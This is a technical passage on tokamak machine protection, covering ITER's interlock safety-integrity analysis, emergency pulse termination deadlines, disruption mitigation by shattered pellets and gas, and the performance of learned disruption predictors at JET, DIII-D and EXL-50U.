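ITER designs its interlocks to IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions needed no more than once a year, each level sets a range for the probability that the function fails when needed. For functions needed more often or continuously, it sets a range for dangerous failures per hour:

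| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

ITER's most demanding interlock functions need the equivalent of SIL 3. Barrera and colleagues calculate 1.3 to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the fast plant controller, which is 13 to 16 per cent of the SIL 3 limit. That is about one dangerous failure every 7,000 to 9,000 years of operation.

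But a low failure rate is not sufficient. The standard also considers the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are either harmless or detected:

SFF = 1 − λ_DU / λ_total

Here λ_DU is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and λ_total is the rate of all failures. The fast controller reaches 85 per cent, but ITER states that SIL 3 requires more than 90 per cent. The controller therefore meets one hardware criterion for SIL 3 but misses another. ITER's list of approved controllers gives an integrity level for the PLCs but only a failure rate for the fast hardware.

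The standard also has rules for preventing design errors, which redundancy cannot remove if both channels run the same design. García-Siguero, Carpeño and colleagues tried to apply these rules to the fast hardware and reported the results in 2022. Engineers program the CompactRIO in a graphical language, LabVIEW, and LabVIEW generates the code that configures the chip. The standard gives guidance for code written in a hardware description language, but users cannot normally see the code LabVIEW generates.

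The team reproduced the chip's configuration with the chip maker's own tools and analysed the structure of the generated code. They also checked its timing, simulated the complete system and tested it on real hardware. They were able to isolate a critical module from the rest of the logic and verify the isolation. However, they could not cover every item in the standard, and some checks remained partial because the team lacked information about National Instruments' internal components. They called the effort "tremendously high". That effort was for logic that engineers had designed to a specification, which a trained neural network does not have in the same sense.

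The team also examined radiation, which can flip a bit in the chip's configuration memory. They estimated one such upset per chip every 23.8 years, or about 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 48 times the SIL 3 limit for dangerous failures. Many upsets would be harmless, but the team concluded that the design needed a way to detect and correct them, and found that they could add one.

Kitazawa, Okayama and colleagues (2014), in *RAMI analysis of the ITER CIS*, predicted that the central interlock as a whole would have an availability of 99.86 per cent over two years, or about 25 hours of downtime, after measures to reduce the main risks. They judged this sufficient for the project's requirement, but Marqueta and Vergara give that requirement as 99.9 per cent, which the prediction meets only after rounding. The analysis also used the conceptual design, and availability measures how often the interlock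 is ready for operation, not how often it would miss a trip.

### Interlocks on other machines

The interlock system of the Chinese tokamak EAST has a similar structure. *The Upgrade of EAST Safety and Interlock System* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes an older system of PLCs that took about 4 milliseconds to respond. The upgrade kept PLCs for slow systems such as water cooling and added an FPGA that responds within 50 microseconds, half a cycle of EAST's plasma control system. It also added hardwired circuits that respond in less than 1 microsecond and switch off some of the heating if the plasma current falls too low. If the plasma control system fails completely, the interlock stops the heating and fuelling and runs down the current in all superconducting coils except the toroidal ones. Unlike ITER, EAST combines machine protection with personnel safety, so the same central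 system also supervises the machine hall's shielding doors and radiation monitors.

MAST-U, a British tokamak, has to protect its coils against dangerous combinations of currents that are each acceptable alone. *The real-time protection system for MAST-U* (Hall, Jacquet and Naylor, 2019) describes a network of FPGAs that monitors up to 89 signals and calculates the forces, heating and stored energy in the coils. It can respond within 200 microseconds, and filtering out noise accounts for most of the delay. The system can stop the power supplies directly, request a gradual stop from the plasma control system or move the plasma through the vertical controller. Only the direct stop is independent of the controllers. A simpler hardwired system provides backup protection for the toroidal coils and the solenoid.

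Wendelstein 7-X in Germany is a stellarator, which twists its magnetic field with specially shaped coils and so does not need a large plasma current. Its fast interlock therefore does not have to deal with a current of millions of amperes, and protects the vessel by switching off the heating. In *The Fast Interlock system of W7-X*, Vilbrandt, Schacht and colleagues set a limit of 100 milliseconds from measurement to switch-off, and allowed the central logic only about 1 millisecond of this to leave the sensors as much time as possible. The heating stops within about 5 microseconds.

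During the first week of operation in 2018, this interlock stopped 22 of 115 plasma discharges. Vilbrandt and colleagues considered all 22 trips justified. In one discharge, the plasma's temperature began to fall at 6.0 seconds, but the interlock had no access to the temperature measurement and tripped only at 6.5 seconds, when another sensor showed a drop in the plasma's energy. Vilbrandt and colleagues doubt that the system can formally reach a SIL, because it relies on specially built instruments, and they plan to compensate with redundancy.

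A later upgrade gave up speed in the central logic. *Enhancements of the Fast Interlock System for Wendelstein 7-X operational phase OP2.1* (Schacht, Wölk and colleagues, 2022) describes replacing the original processor, which had a cycle of about 1 microsecond, with a PLC that has a cycle of up to 10 milliseconds. The new system handles more heating systems and sensors, and its cycle is still well within the original limit of 100 milliseconds.

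### Setting and checking the limits

An interlock with perfect hardware still fails if someone sets the wrong limit. On EAST, engineers set the thresholds of the hardwired circuits with an adjustable resistor, which makes them hard to change by accident. But experimental machines also need limits that vary from pulse to pulse. MAST-U keeps its thresholds in a database and can load new ones before each pulse. Its engineers planned to test the complete system with lowered thresholds, to cause real trips at harmless currents. Wendelstein 7-X sends each new value to the instrument and reads it back to confirm that it arrived correctly.

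Karkinsky, Van Herck and colleagues, in *Integrated Supervision for Conventional and Machine-Protection Configuration Parameters at ITER*, describe a more elaborate process for ITER:

1. A configuration system takes the planned experiment from the pulse schedule and checks it against the operating limits.
2. It converts the plan into settings for each plant system and checks that these do not violate the machine's limits.
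3. The plant interlock supplies a random number, from which the configuration system computes a hash, a short code that changes if the settings change.
4. The central interlock checks that the plant interlock may be modified at that moment, logs the hash and authorises it over a separate protocol.
5. The plant interlock receives the settings, computes its own hash and loads them only if the two match.

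The interlock can repeat the comparison during operation to detect corrupted memory. However, it may suspend the affected protective functions while it waits for new settings, so the central interlock has to check the machine's state first.

The hash shows only that the settings arrived unchanged, so only the earlier checks can catch a wrong limit. The engineers who develop each plant interlock still had to decide which settings could endanger the machine. The project plans to rate how far each checking step can be trusted and to keep records that let engineers replay the whole process. The protocol's security also rests on the assumption that everyone on the network is known and has no malicious intent.

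Operators sometimes need to mask an interlock, for example during maintenance, and an accidental mask could disable protection altogether. ITER's protocol therefore requires three messages in the right order and within a time limit, each identifying the controller and the signal. In *Applying Model Checking to Critical PLC Applications*, Fernández, Darvas and colleagues tested the program with model checking, which searches a mathematical model of the software for any sequence of events that breaks a stated requirement. They found sequences in which the controller accepted a mask although some messages had arrived out of order, and others in which it ignored an operator's request to abort. Their model did not include the checks on the operators' side, and when they published in 2017, they had not yet established whether these were real faults or errors in the requirements or the model.

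The newest settings are for emergency pulse termination, which gives the plasma control system a limited time to end a pulse before the interlocks act. A table of 42 rows and 32 columns holds the deadlines, and Karkinsky and colleagues (2026) store two copies of it in error-correcting memory. They call their system the first to carry such settings from the pulse schedule to the interlock layer in compliance with IEC 61508. They had not yet defined the procedures for filling in the table, but intend to base them on hazard analyses. The pulse schedule also programs the plasma control system, so, as with JET's shared tool, one mistake could affect both the controller and its protection unless a check catches it.

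## Shutting a plasma down without harming the machine

Engineers often design a machine to fall into a harmless state, called a fail-safe state, when something breaks. For many machines this just means cutting the power. A tokamak at full current has no such state, because an abrupt stop sends the plasma's heat and current into the wall and the vessel. Engineers therefore have to decide how quickly the interlock layer should end a pulse, as well as when.

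### What a stop costs

Vergara listed "not-so-safe" fail-safe states as a peculiarity of ITER's interlocks, because after an internal fault engineers cannot always tell which output settings would be safe. Vergara also warned that for some interlock actions "the cure is worse than the disease", because the machine can withstand only a limited number of fast coil discharges and unmitigated disruptions.

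One emergency action can also make another necessary. A fast discharge of the coils during a pulse creates forces between the coils and the plasma. Zaera-Sanz and colleagues therefore require the magnet interlock to request disruption mitigation as well, depending on the operating state.

An emergency stop at JET damaged the machine's new metal wall within 100 pulses of the wall's first plasma. *Design, manufacture and initial operation of the beryllium components* (2013) reports that the coils shut down just after a plasma had formed, and the plasma then ran short of fuel. With too few particles to slow them down, electrons accelerated into beams that melted one or two of the small blocks on the surface of the inner wall. The failure revealed a weakness that had never shown up with the old carbon wall, because plasmas there would not have survived that kind of start. The damage was minor,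 and the engineers quickly fixed the cause.

ITER plans to track such wear with a disruption budget. Lehnen's *Plasma disruption management in ITER* (2016) explains that each disruption uses up part of an allowance, which depends on metal fatigue, forces on the structure, wall erosion and how often mitigation succeeds. ITER's load categories allow about 400 Category II disruptions over the machine's life, but only one or two in Category III, the most severe. Category III includes a hot plasma drifting into the wall after a loss of magnetic control. Federici and colleagues assume that this will happen in 1 per cent of pulses, so without mitigation ITER would use up its Category III allowance in 100 to 200 high-current pulses.

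According to Jachmich's *ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (2025), a successfully mitigated disruption counts as Category I and uses none of the budget. It still reduces operating time, according to the *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023).

For operation at high current and energy, Lehnen set a target of disruptions in about 1 per cent of pulses, with successful mitigation of about 95 per cent of thermal quenches and 99 per cent of current quenches. Together, these targets allow one unmitigated thermal quench in 2,000 pulses and one unmitigated current quench in 10,000. ITER has since changed its first wall from beryllium to tungsten. Jachmich, Lehnen and colleagues report in *ITER Disruption Mitigation System Design and Application Strategy* (2025) that this relaxes the limits on heat but not on forces.

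### How fast a controlled shutdown can be

The ordinary ramp-down is the gentlest way to end a pulse, but its speed has a physical limit. The solenoid can quickly change the voltage at the plasma's edge, but the change spreads inwards slowly because a hot plasma conducts well. If the ramp is too fast, the current falls first at the edge and the remaining current concentrates in the centre, which makes the plasma's vertical position harder to control.

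Van Mulders and Sauter (2026), in *On the timescales of controlled termination of tokamak plasmas*, propose a simple measure of this limit:

τ = L_i / R

Here L_i is the plasma's internal inductance, which relates its current to the magnetic energy stored inside it, and R is the plasma's electrical resistance. The calculated τ is 0.033 seconds for TCV, 2.9 seconds for JET, 63 seconds for ITER and 167 seconds for DEMO, a planned European power plant. Ramping the current down faster than τ requires a reversed voltage at the edge, which drives current backwards in an outer layer of the plasma. Shrinking the plasma and making it rounder counteracts this and might allow a faster ramp.

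The simulated ramp-downs end at 20 per cent of full current, which is 3 MA for ITER. Below that level, ITER's physicists expect even an unmitigated disruption to be benign. The calculation covers only plasmas without outside heating or fusion power, so a burning plasma will need extra time to stop burning first.

*A simple model of current ramp down in the ITER tokamak* (Fitzpatrick, 2026) tested whether tearing modes would grow as the plasma current was ramped down. A ramp of about a minute was stable if the plasma was hot enough at the start. At twice the speed, a tearing mode came "uncomfortably close" to locking to the vessel, although Fitzpatrick judged it would probably remain harmless. At four times the speed, it almost certainly locked, which usually leads to a disruption. A colder plasma was already unstable before the ramp began, which suggests that cutting all the heating at once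 could make a controlled shutdown harder. The model treats the plasma as a straight cylinder with a round cross-section, so its exact thresholds may not apply to ITER.

### ITER's emergency pulse termination

A minute is too long for some faults. For others, the interlock layer can wait before it acts, and ITER's emergency pulse termination uses that time. Karkinsky and colleagues contrast it with immediate termination, in which the plasma control system is no longer in control and the interlocks discharge the poloidal field coils and the solenoid through resistors as fast as possible and trigger disruption mitigation. They write that the plasma must shut down within "a few 100ths of ms", which must mean a few hundred milliseconds, since the current alone needs at least 50 ms to decay safely.

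The delayed version works as follows:

1. Plant interlocks translate each fault into one of 42 stop codes. The codes travel over a hardwired link to two processing nodes in separate server rooms, with checksums and sequence numbers to reveal transmission errors.
2. Each node looks up the code in a table, which gives a deadline for each of 32 possible actions. These include blocking the heating, setting some coil voltages to zero, triggering disruption mitigation and discharging the coils. The project chose 32 to leave room for future needs.
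3. Each action has its own counter. If the new deadline is shorter than the time left on the counter, it replaces that time. Otherwise the counter carries on.
4. The plasma control system receives the active stop codes from both nodes and starts to end the pulse.
5. When a counter reaches zero, the node requests the corresponding action from the interlocks.
6. A stop code latches, meaning that it stays active even if the fault disappears. It clears only when the pulse has ended, with no plasma current, the heating off and blocked, and the poloidal field coils, solenoid and correction coils fully discharged.

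The counters start each pulse at 5,000 seconds and count down only when a deadline sets them below 4,000. ITER's longest pulse is 3,000 seconds, so without a fault, a counter never runs out. The logic runs in gate-array hardware, which repeats its checks every 100 microseconds and updates the counters in steps of 500 microseconds.

The replacement rule amounts to taking a minimum. If fault i occurs at time t_i and the table gives it a deadline d_ij for action j, the interlocks will take that action at

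T_j = min over i of (t_i + d_ij)

There can be any number of faults, and their order does not matter. Another fault can bring an action forward but never postpone it.

Each node also monitors a heartbeat from the plasma control system, a regular signal that shows the system is still running. Karkinsky and colleagues do not specify what happens if the heartbeat is lost. The heartbeat cannot show whether the controller is reducing the current, but the counters run down whether or not it is.

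The team has validated a prototype of the system on a platform that reproduces real operation as closely as possible, but still has to verify extensively how the system tolerates faults. ITER will need the finished version at the start of integrated commissioning, when the plasma control system should first operate the magnets. The coil power supplies will probably use it first, as they have many faults that could otherwise cause long delays.

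### A worked example

The faults and deadlines in this example are illustrative and do not come from ITER's table. ITER is running at 15 MA when a fault sets a 30-second deadline for immediate termination. Ten seconds later, a second fault sets a 5-second deadline for the same action. The last column is based on a controller that starts a ramp-down at once and lowers the current by 0.2 MA per second, which would take it from 15 to 3 MA in a minute.

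| Time | Event | Time left on counter | Plasma current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First fault, 30 s deadline | 30 s | 15 MA |
| 10 s | Just before the second fault | 20 s | 13 MA |
| 10 s | Second fault, 5 s deadline | 5 s | 13 MA |
| 15 s | Interlocks act | 0 s | 12 MA |

If a third fault with a 10-second deadline occurred at 12 seconds, the counter would stay at 3 seconds.

The magnetic energy is roughly proportional to the square of the current, so about 64 per cent of it remains at 12 MA. The controller can also lower the fusion power and the heating, which removes part of the plasma's 350 MJ of heat. It has to do this carefully, since a rapid loss of heat can shift the plasma sideways. Doubling the ramp rate would bring the current down to 9 MA by the time the interlocks act, but with less margin against a tearing mode. Quadrupling the rate would probably cause the disruption that the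 controller is trying to avoid, according to Fitzpatrick's results.

If the controller does nothing, the interlocks still act at 15 seconds, but on a plasma with its full current and heat. Mitigation then has to handle all of that energy, and a failure would do much more damage.

Without the second fault, the current would have fallen to 9 MA by the first deadline. Jachmich and colleagues estimate that ITER must mitigate the heat from the current's magnetic energy at currents above 11 MA, and may have to control the forces above 8.4 MA. Thirty seconds of controlled ramp-down would therefore bring the current below the heat threshold and close to the force threshold, but after only 15 seconds it would still be above both.

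### Cooperation without dependence

This design follows a rule Vergara stated in 2013, that "hard" interlocks always back up "soft" interlock actions, which are carried out together with the ordinary controls. The hard interlocks can therefore stop the plasma even if the controller is broken, though a good controller can make the stop gentler.

The delay is risky because a controller that may be faulty keeps steering the plasma until the counter reaches zero. A 30-second deadline is safe only if the machine can withstand what the controller might do in that time, or if other interlocks detect that conditions are worsening and shorten the deadline. Whoever fills in the table has to allow for a controller that makes matters worse as well as one that does nothing.

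The interlock layer does not depend on how the controller works, so a learned controller could receive the same stop codes. If it responded badly, the interlocks would still end its control at the deadline, but they would have to stop a plasma with more energy left in it, which could do more damage.

### JET's graded stops

JET arrived at a similar arrangement by adding gentler stops that act before its existing ones. *Centralised Coordinated Control to Protect the JET ITER-like Wall*, by Stephen, Arnoux and colleagues, describes the older protection as a hardwired system for the basic plant with the Pulse Termination Network above it. If a key system failed or a measurement went outside its limits, the network sent a latched stop signal to all the control systems. Each then ran a shutdown sequence that was fixed for the whole experiment and took no account of hot spots on the wall.

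After JET replaced its carbon tiles with beryllium and tungsten, which tolerate heat less well, a standard stop could overload part of the wall. The engineers added a Real-Time Protection Sequencer, which was meant to act before the older systems had to.

The sequencer's mildest response was to switch off a single heating unit. JET had 16 neutral beam injectors, and the shine-through from each one heated a known area of the wall. If that area became too hot, the sequencer switched off the injector responsible and others could make up the lost power, so the pulse continued.

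If this was not enough, the sequencer ended the pulse early. It could override the controllers' targets for shape, current, density and heating with a programmed sequence, for example lowering the beam power from 10 to 6 megawatts over a set time. It could also jump to the ramp-down the operators had planned for the end of the pulse. Early in a pulse, before the main heating, it could trigger the Pulse Termination Network.

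To keep this manageable, the engineers grouped hundreds of fault conditions into seven triggers and chose a response for each trigger in each phase of the pulse. In their example, a hot spot in the divertor activated the Pulse Termination Network during the first part of the heating phase, but during the second part it made the pulse jump to the planned ramp-down. *Robust configuration of the JET Real-Time Protection Sequencer* (Edwards, Carvalho and colleagues) describes a later version that operators could still program for each pulse.

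On JET, a second fault could start a second response only in some combinations, because it was sometimes better to let the first response finish. *Operational experience and evolution of the Real Time Protection Sequencer on JET* (Lomas, 2018) reports that the rules for one response following another were among the issues that led the team to change the software. ITER's counters avoid this problem by always keeping the earliest deadline, but they leave the choice of a suitable ramp-down to the plasma control system.

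JET's engineers also planned for a failure of the sequencer. The Pulse Termination Network monitored a hardware watchdog signal that showed whether the sequencer was running, and the sequencer triggered the network if it lost contact with a controller or a source of alarms. But the network still needed the control systems to carry out the shutdown sequence. ITER's counters end in actions that the interlocks take themselves, so they protect better against an unresponsive controller.

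JET stopped some pulses for reasons other than danger. *Real Time Control Developments at JET in Preparation for Deuterium-Tritium Operation*, by Lennholm, Carvalho and colleagues, describes a check that ended a pulse if it produced too few neutrons, to save tritium and the machine's limited neutron budget. For plasmas heading towards a disruption, JET had several shutdown sequences, each suited to a different cause. If a disruption became unavoidable, a valve injected a large amount of gas.

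### Gas and shattered pellets

Injecting material is the last resort, used when the alternative is an unmitigated disruption. ITER will use shattered pellets of frozen hydrogen or neon. A full-size pellet is 57 millimetres long and 28.5 wide. High-pressure gas fires it at about 500 metres per second against an angled surface, which breaks it into fragments just before it enters the plasma. Jachmich and colleagues describe 27 injectors that can deliver their material within about 17 milliseconds of a trigger from the interlock layer, faster than the several tens of milliseconds that Walker and colleagues give for mitigation in general.

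Neon radiates the plasma's energy as light, which spreads the heat over the whole wall. The amount of neon also determines how fast the current decays. According to Jachmich, the plasma must absorb between 5 × 10²¹ and 3.5 × 10²² neon atoms for the decay to take 50 to 150 milliseconds. A pellet of pure neon contains about 45 times the upper limit, so the standard pellet is hydrogen with about 2 per cent neon.

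The hydrogen makes the plasma denser and cooler, which helps prevent runaway electrons. *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* gives a limit of 150,000 amperes for the runaway current, which is 1 per cent of the full plasma current. The limit depends on where and how the electrons hit the wall.

These aims conflict. More neon makes the current decay faster, which encourages runaway electrons. More hydrogen suppresses them, but if a beam forms anyway, the hydrogen that the plasma did not absorb can make it more destructive. Operators would normally inject hydrogen into the beam to trigger a fast instability that scatters the electrons over a wide area, and too much leftover gas weakens this effect. Jachmich and colleagues estimate that a deuterium-tritium plasma must absorb about 2 × 10²⁴ hydrogen atoms to avoid runaways, but the gas limit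 allows only 0.9 to 1.7 × 10²⁴ to be injected. A single full-size pellet exceeds that range. They are adding smaller pellets for the first research campaign and will use its results to choose later sizes.

SPARC's designers chose gas instead of pellets. *Preparing disruption solutions for tokamak power plants* (Sweeney, Battaglia and colleagues, 2024) reports that a prototype valve delivered its full load in a 2-millisecond burst. SPARC will have six such valves, and two of them can deliver the full amount of gas. The plasma then absorbs only about 40 per cent of it, however, rather than more than 80 per cent.

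SPARC will also have a coil that disperses runaway electrons, powered by the changing plasma current. In early operation, the plasma control system has to close the coil's switch, which takes about 50 milliseconds. The designers expect to replace it later with a switch that triggers by itself in less than 0.1 milliseconds. Until then, the coil depends on the controller at the moment when the controller is most likely to have failed.

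ITER's system passed its final design review in 2024. Jachmich's schedule puts manufacturing in 2027 to 2029, installation in 2032 and 2033, and the first injection into a plasma in 2034. US ITER's *Disruption Mitigation* (2026) describes prototype injectors on existing tokamaks and continuing analysis of the JET experiments. ITER's first campaign will include deliberate disruptions at gradually higher currents, and the project will revise its budget as it measures the loads. The first wall will have no water cooling during this campaign, so a runaway beam that hits it cannot cause a leak there.

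How well mitigation works also depends on the state of the plasma. In simulations that Jachmich and colleagues cite, a full-performance plasma absorbed 78 per cent of the injected material, but a cooler one at the same current absorbed only 16 per cent of a full-size pellet. They expect poor absorption in plasmas that are about to disrupt, for example because impurities have cooled the core. An earlier trigger would inject the material while the plasma was better able to absorb it, but it would also end some pulses that the controller could have saved.

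## Deciding when to trip, and learned detectors inside the protection layer

For many hazards, the interlock trips when a measured quantity passes a fixed limit. Disruptions are harder, because once the plasma's heat has reached the wall it is too late to inject material to protect it. The trigger has to respond to signs that a disruption is coming, and some of the best detectors of those signs are learned. Several tokamaks therefore have learned detectors in their protection systems, so they don't fit the simple model of a learned controller inside an entirely non-learned safety layer.

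### Direct limits and predictors

Coil current and wall temperature are direct limits in the strict sense. Engineers can calculate the current at which the forces on a coil become too large for its supports, and set the limit below it without knowing anything about the plasma. The hardware that enforces coil limits can be quite complex, although the limits still come from the design of the coils. *NSTX-U Digital Coil Protection System Software Detailed Design* (Erickson, Tchilinguirian and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers at an American spherical tokamak replaced its analogue coil protection with software on a conventional computer, partly to make it easier to extend.

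Locked-mode amplitude is a less clear case. A locked mode is a tearing mode that has stopped rotating relative to the vessel. A threshold on its amplitude is a predictor with one input, because locked modes do little harm to the machine by themselves but tend to precede disruptions. The threshold looks like any other limit because magnetic sensors measure the amplitude directly.

Larger predictors combine several signals, such as density, radiation and plasma position, into one score. Training on past pulses determines how much each signal counts. Such a predictor can detect combinations that no single threshold would catch, but nobody can derive its boundary from the machine's design.

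Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, divide a warning system into a predictor, which estimates the risk, and an alarm policy, which determines the response. The policy can be an explicit rule even if the predictor is a neural network. That helps engineers tune the system, but the rule cannot correct a wrong estimate, so a system that applies a fixed threshold to a learned score is still a learned detector.

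### Setting the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that the plasma is about to disrupt. If the interlock trips, there is a probability 1 − p that it has ended a healthy pulse, at a cost C_false. If it doesn't trip, there is a probability p of an unmitigated disruption, which costs C_miss more than a mitigated one. Tripping is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) C_false < p C_miss

which rearranges to

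p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false trip, the threshold is a probability of 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, so the interlock should trip even when the plasma would probably have been fine.

This threshold is close to the rate at which ordinary pulses disrupt on a well-run machine. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) gives 3 to 4 per cent for routine pulses at JET, and Xing and colleagues cite a survey of 2,309 JET disruptions in which better operating methods brought the rate down from about 15 per cent to below 4. At 4 per cent, the odds of a disruption are 1 to 24 before any sensor reading. The threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 20, so a reading only 1.2 times as likely before a disruption as otherwise would cross it. If a miss were more than 24 times as bad as a false trip, the rule would end every pulse at the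 start.

The rule goes wrong there because it assumes one decision per pulse, whereas the interlock repeats the decision every millisecond or so and can wait as long as there will still be time to respond. The relevant p is the probability of a disruption within the time the response takes. That time is tens of milliseconds for gas or pellet injection and up to a minute for a controlled ramp-down on ITER, so the two responses require different predictions.

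Many predictors do not provide this number. Koshizuka and Yaguchi point out that the usual classifier learns to recognise a plasma heading for a disruption, but not when the disruption will occur. They trained networks to estimate the risk of disruption within a fixed period, using a training target that falls gradually as the time remaining increases. On recorded data from three tokamaks, with a deadline of 40 milliseconds before the disruption, this worked better than deep-learning models of the full time to disruption. The alarms were still of limited quality on two of the three machines. They also varied strongly with the random seed used in training, so two networks trained in the same way on the same data could trip on different pulses.

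### Base rates and false trips

Consider 1,000 pulses, of which 4 per cent disrupt, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of disruptions and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other pulses:

| | Pulse would disrupt | Pulse would not disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trips | 38 | 48 |
| Detector does not trip | 2 | 912 |

More than half of the trips are false, because there are 24 times as many healthy pulses as disrupting ones. The detector may still be good. If a false trip does one unit of harm and a miss does 20, the total harm is 800 units without the detector and 88 with it. The detector breaks even when a miss is r ≈ 1.3 times as harmful as a false trip (48 + 2r = 40r), so it is worse than having no detector only if stopping a pulse is nearly as harmful as a disruption. On machines where mitigation itself causes wear, the harm from a false trip is closer to the harm from a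 miss than it first appears.

False trips would be much less acceptable in a power plant. Sweeney and colleagues expect ARC, the plant planned to follow SPARC, to run about 90 pulses a day, so a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would mean four or five needless stops daily. They also expect power plants to need a very low rate of missed disruptions, and lowering that rate raises the rate of false alarms. They propose making use of repetition, because a plant that runs the same pulse more than 30,000 times a year can detect small departures from the usual pattern, probably well before the plasma is near a disruption, and respond gently.

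*Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) found that many supposedly false alarms came within 200 milliseconds of a real problem, such as a build-up of impurities or a collapse caused by radiation. The detector had recognised a genuine disturbance, but no disruption followed. Waiting until a warning has persisted for some time can reduce such alarms, but it risks missing more disruptions.

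### Real-time predictors at JET and DIII-D

JET has tested a learned predictor, APODIS, in real time since 2011. *Results of the JET Real-Time Disruption Predictor in the ITER-Like Wall Campaigns* (Vega, Dormido-Canto and colleagues, 2012) describes how it uses support vector machines, which find the boundary that best separates two classes of examples. Its seven inputs are the plasma current, locked-mode amplitude, heating power, internal inductance, density, radiated power and the rate of change of the stored energy. Three classifiers each assess one of the last three 32-millisecond windows, and a fourth combines their results.

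The team trained APODIS on 125 disruptive and 100 safe pulses from the years when JET had a carbon wall, then ran it, without retraining, on plasmas inside the new metal wall. It raised an alarm before 300 of 305 unintentional disruptions and gave 6 false alarms in 651 safe pulses. On average, the alarm came 426 milliseconds before the disruption.

These figures slightly overstate APODIS's performance, because some alarms came too late for mitigation, which took JET at least 30 milliseconds. Vega and colleagues state that APODIS had recognised 90 per cent of disruptions 30 milliseconds beforehand, although their count of 13 late alarms implies about 94 per cent. The existing threshold on locked-mode amplitude had recognised almost 80 per cent by the same point. Four of the six false alarms were triggered by minor disruptions from which the plasma recovered, one by a faulty density signal,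 and one occurred just as the predictor switched on during the current ramp. APODIS missed five disruptions because it updated only every 32 milliseconds, and a version that updated every millisecond caught all five when the team replayed the data.

During these campaigns APODIS ran without triggering any protective action. The system that triggered mitigation used direct signals. *Use of the disruption mitigation valve in closed loop for routine protection* (Reux, Lehnen and colleagues, 2013) reports that JET's gas valve mitigated 67 disruptions in 2011 and 2012, which were detected from locked-mode amplitude and changes in the voltage around the plasma. JET's operators could therefore measure how the learned predictor behaved on a changed machine before anything depended on it.

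Later results justified the precaution. *Disruption Prediction on JET During the ILW Experimental Campaigns* (Moreno, Vega and colleagues, 2016) evaluated the same predictor, still without retraining, on pulses from July 2013 to October 2014. The predictor's false-alarm rate had risen to 2.5 per cent and its success rate had fallen to 85.4 per cent, which meant that the share of disruptions it missed was about nine times as high as before. It had kept working after the change of wall but got worse as the experiments moved on, even though nothing was wrong with its hardware or code.

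JET later placed data-trained detectors closer to the protective action. *PETRA* (2021) describes a platform that runs many event detectors on real-time data and connects them to protective responses. Engineers can add or change detectors in the middle of a campaign, which is convenient for research but very different from the slow, controlled changes that ITER plans for its interlocks. One data-trained detector, installed in JET's real-time network for disruption mitigation, is very small by current standards. According to *Performance analysis of the centroid method predictor* (2022), it uses a single signal, the locked-mode amplitude divided by the plasma current, and compares successive samples with the average disruptive example and the average safe one. It did better than all the other classifiers in PETRA on pulses from June 2019 to March 2020. This example shows that a learned detector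 can be easy to interpret, and the results suggest that a larger one is not always better.

On DIII-D, a random forest predictor, which combines the votes of many decision trees, ran inside the plasma control system for more than 900 pulses. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* that it gave warnings several hundred milliseconds before disruptions and showed which measurements had contributed most. Because it was part of the control system, it could inform the response to a developing problem, but it shared computers with the controllers it was checking.

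Two Asian machines have gone further and used a learned predictor to trigger a response. J-TEXT in China closes its fuelling valve when a neural network predicts that the density is about to cause a disruption, with an average warning of about 40 milliseconds. *Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers on KSTAR in Korea connected real-time prediction to gas injection in a closed loop, and found that a rapid ramp-down combined with gas was the safer strategy for plasmas of about a million amperes.

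### The EXL-50U predictor

The system that Zhou and colleagues built for EXL-50U in 2026 covers every step from sensor to gas valve. Its predictor uses eight signals:

- radiation from the core and from the lower edge of the plasma
- the plasma current and the reference value for it
- the current in the toroidal field coils
- the density along a line through the core
- the plasma's vertical and horizontal displacement

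Locked-mode signals and the reconstructed equilibrium were not available in real time, so the predictor does without two of the most useful indicators.

The network is a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along the recent history of each signal and uses no future data. It has three blocks of two convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 128 filters, and the spacing between the samples that each filter combines doubles from block to block. After each block, an attention step adjusts the weight of each channel. The team trained the network on a single consumer graphics card, using 20-millisecond slices of earlier pulses. Of the 802 pulses in the training and validation data, 537 had disrupted. Because this share is so high, the team has to calibrate the network's output score, which can't be read directly as the p in the cost formula.

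The hardware samples the signals 200,000 times a second and averages them down to 10,000 samples a second. A shared-memory network passes them to the inference computer, which runs the model every millisecond. Acquisition and inference take 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds each. In 10,000 measurements from ten pulses, the total delay exceeded 1 millisecond only three times. These exclude the first 200 milliseconds after start-up, when the software is still optimising itself and runs more slowly. The team's remedy is to warm up the model before the pulse.

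In the online test, a warning counted only if it came at least 15 milliseconds before the disruption. Among 160 pulses, the predictor caught 42 disruptions and missed 9, a detection rate of 82.4 per cent. It gave false alarms on 18 of the other 109 pulses, or 16.5 per cent. The false-alarm rate had been 7.2 per cent in cross-validation on the earlier pulses, where the training and test data came from the same mix of operating periods. As at JET, performance on later experiments was worse than a test on shuffled data had suggested.

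The team tested the gas valve separately. It opens fully within 0.5 milliseconds and delivered just over 2 × 10²¹ particles at the highest voltage, compared with a design capacity of 5 × 10²¹ neon atoms. In pulse 14814, after the predictor's test series, they injected gas into a plasma with a steady core temperature. The temperature collapsed about 5 milliseconds after the trigger, and the current began to fall about 13 milliseconds after the trigger. The 5-millisecond figure is uncertain because the instrument measured temperature only every 20 milliseconds.

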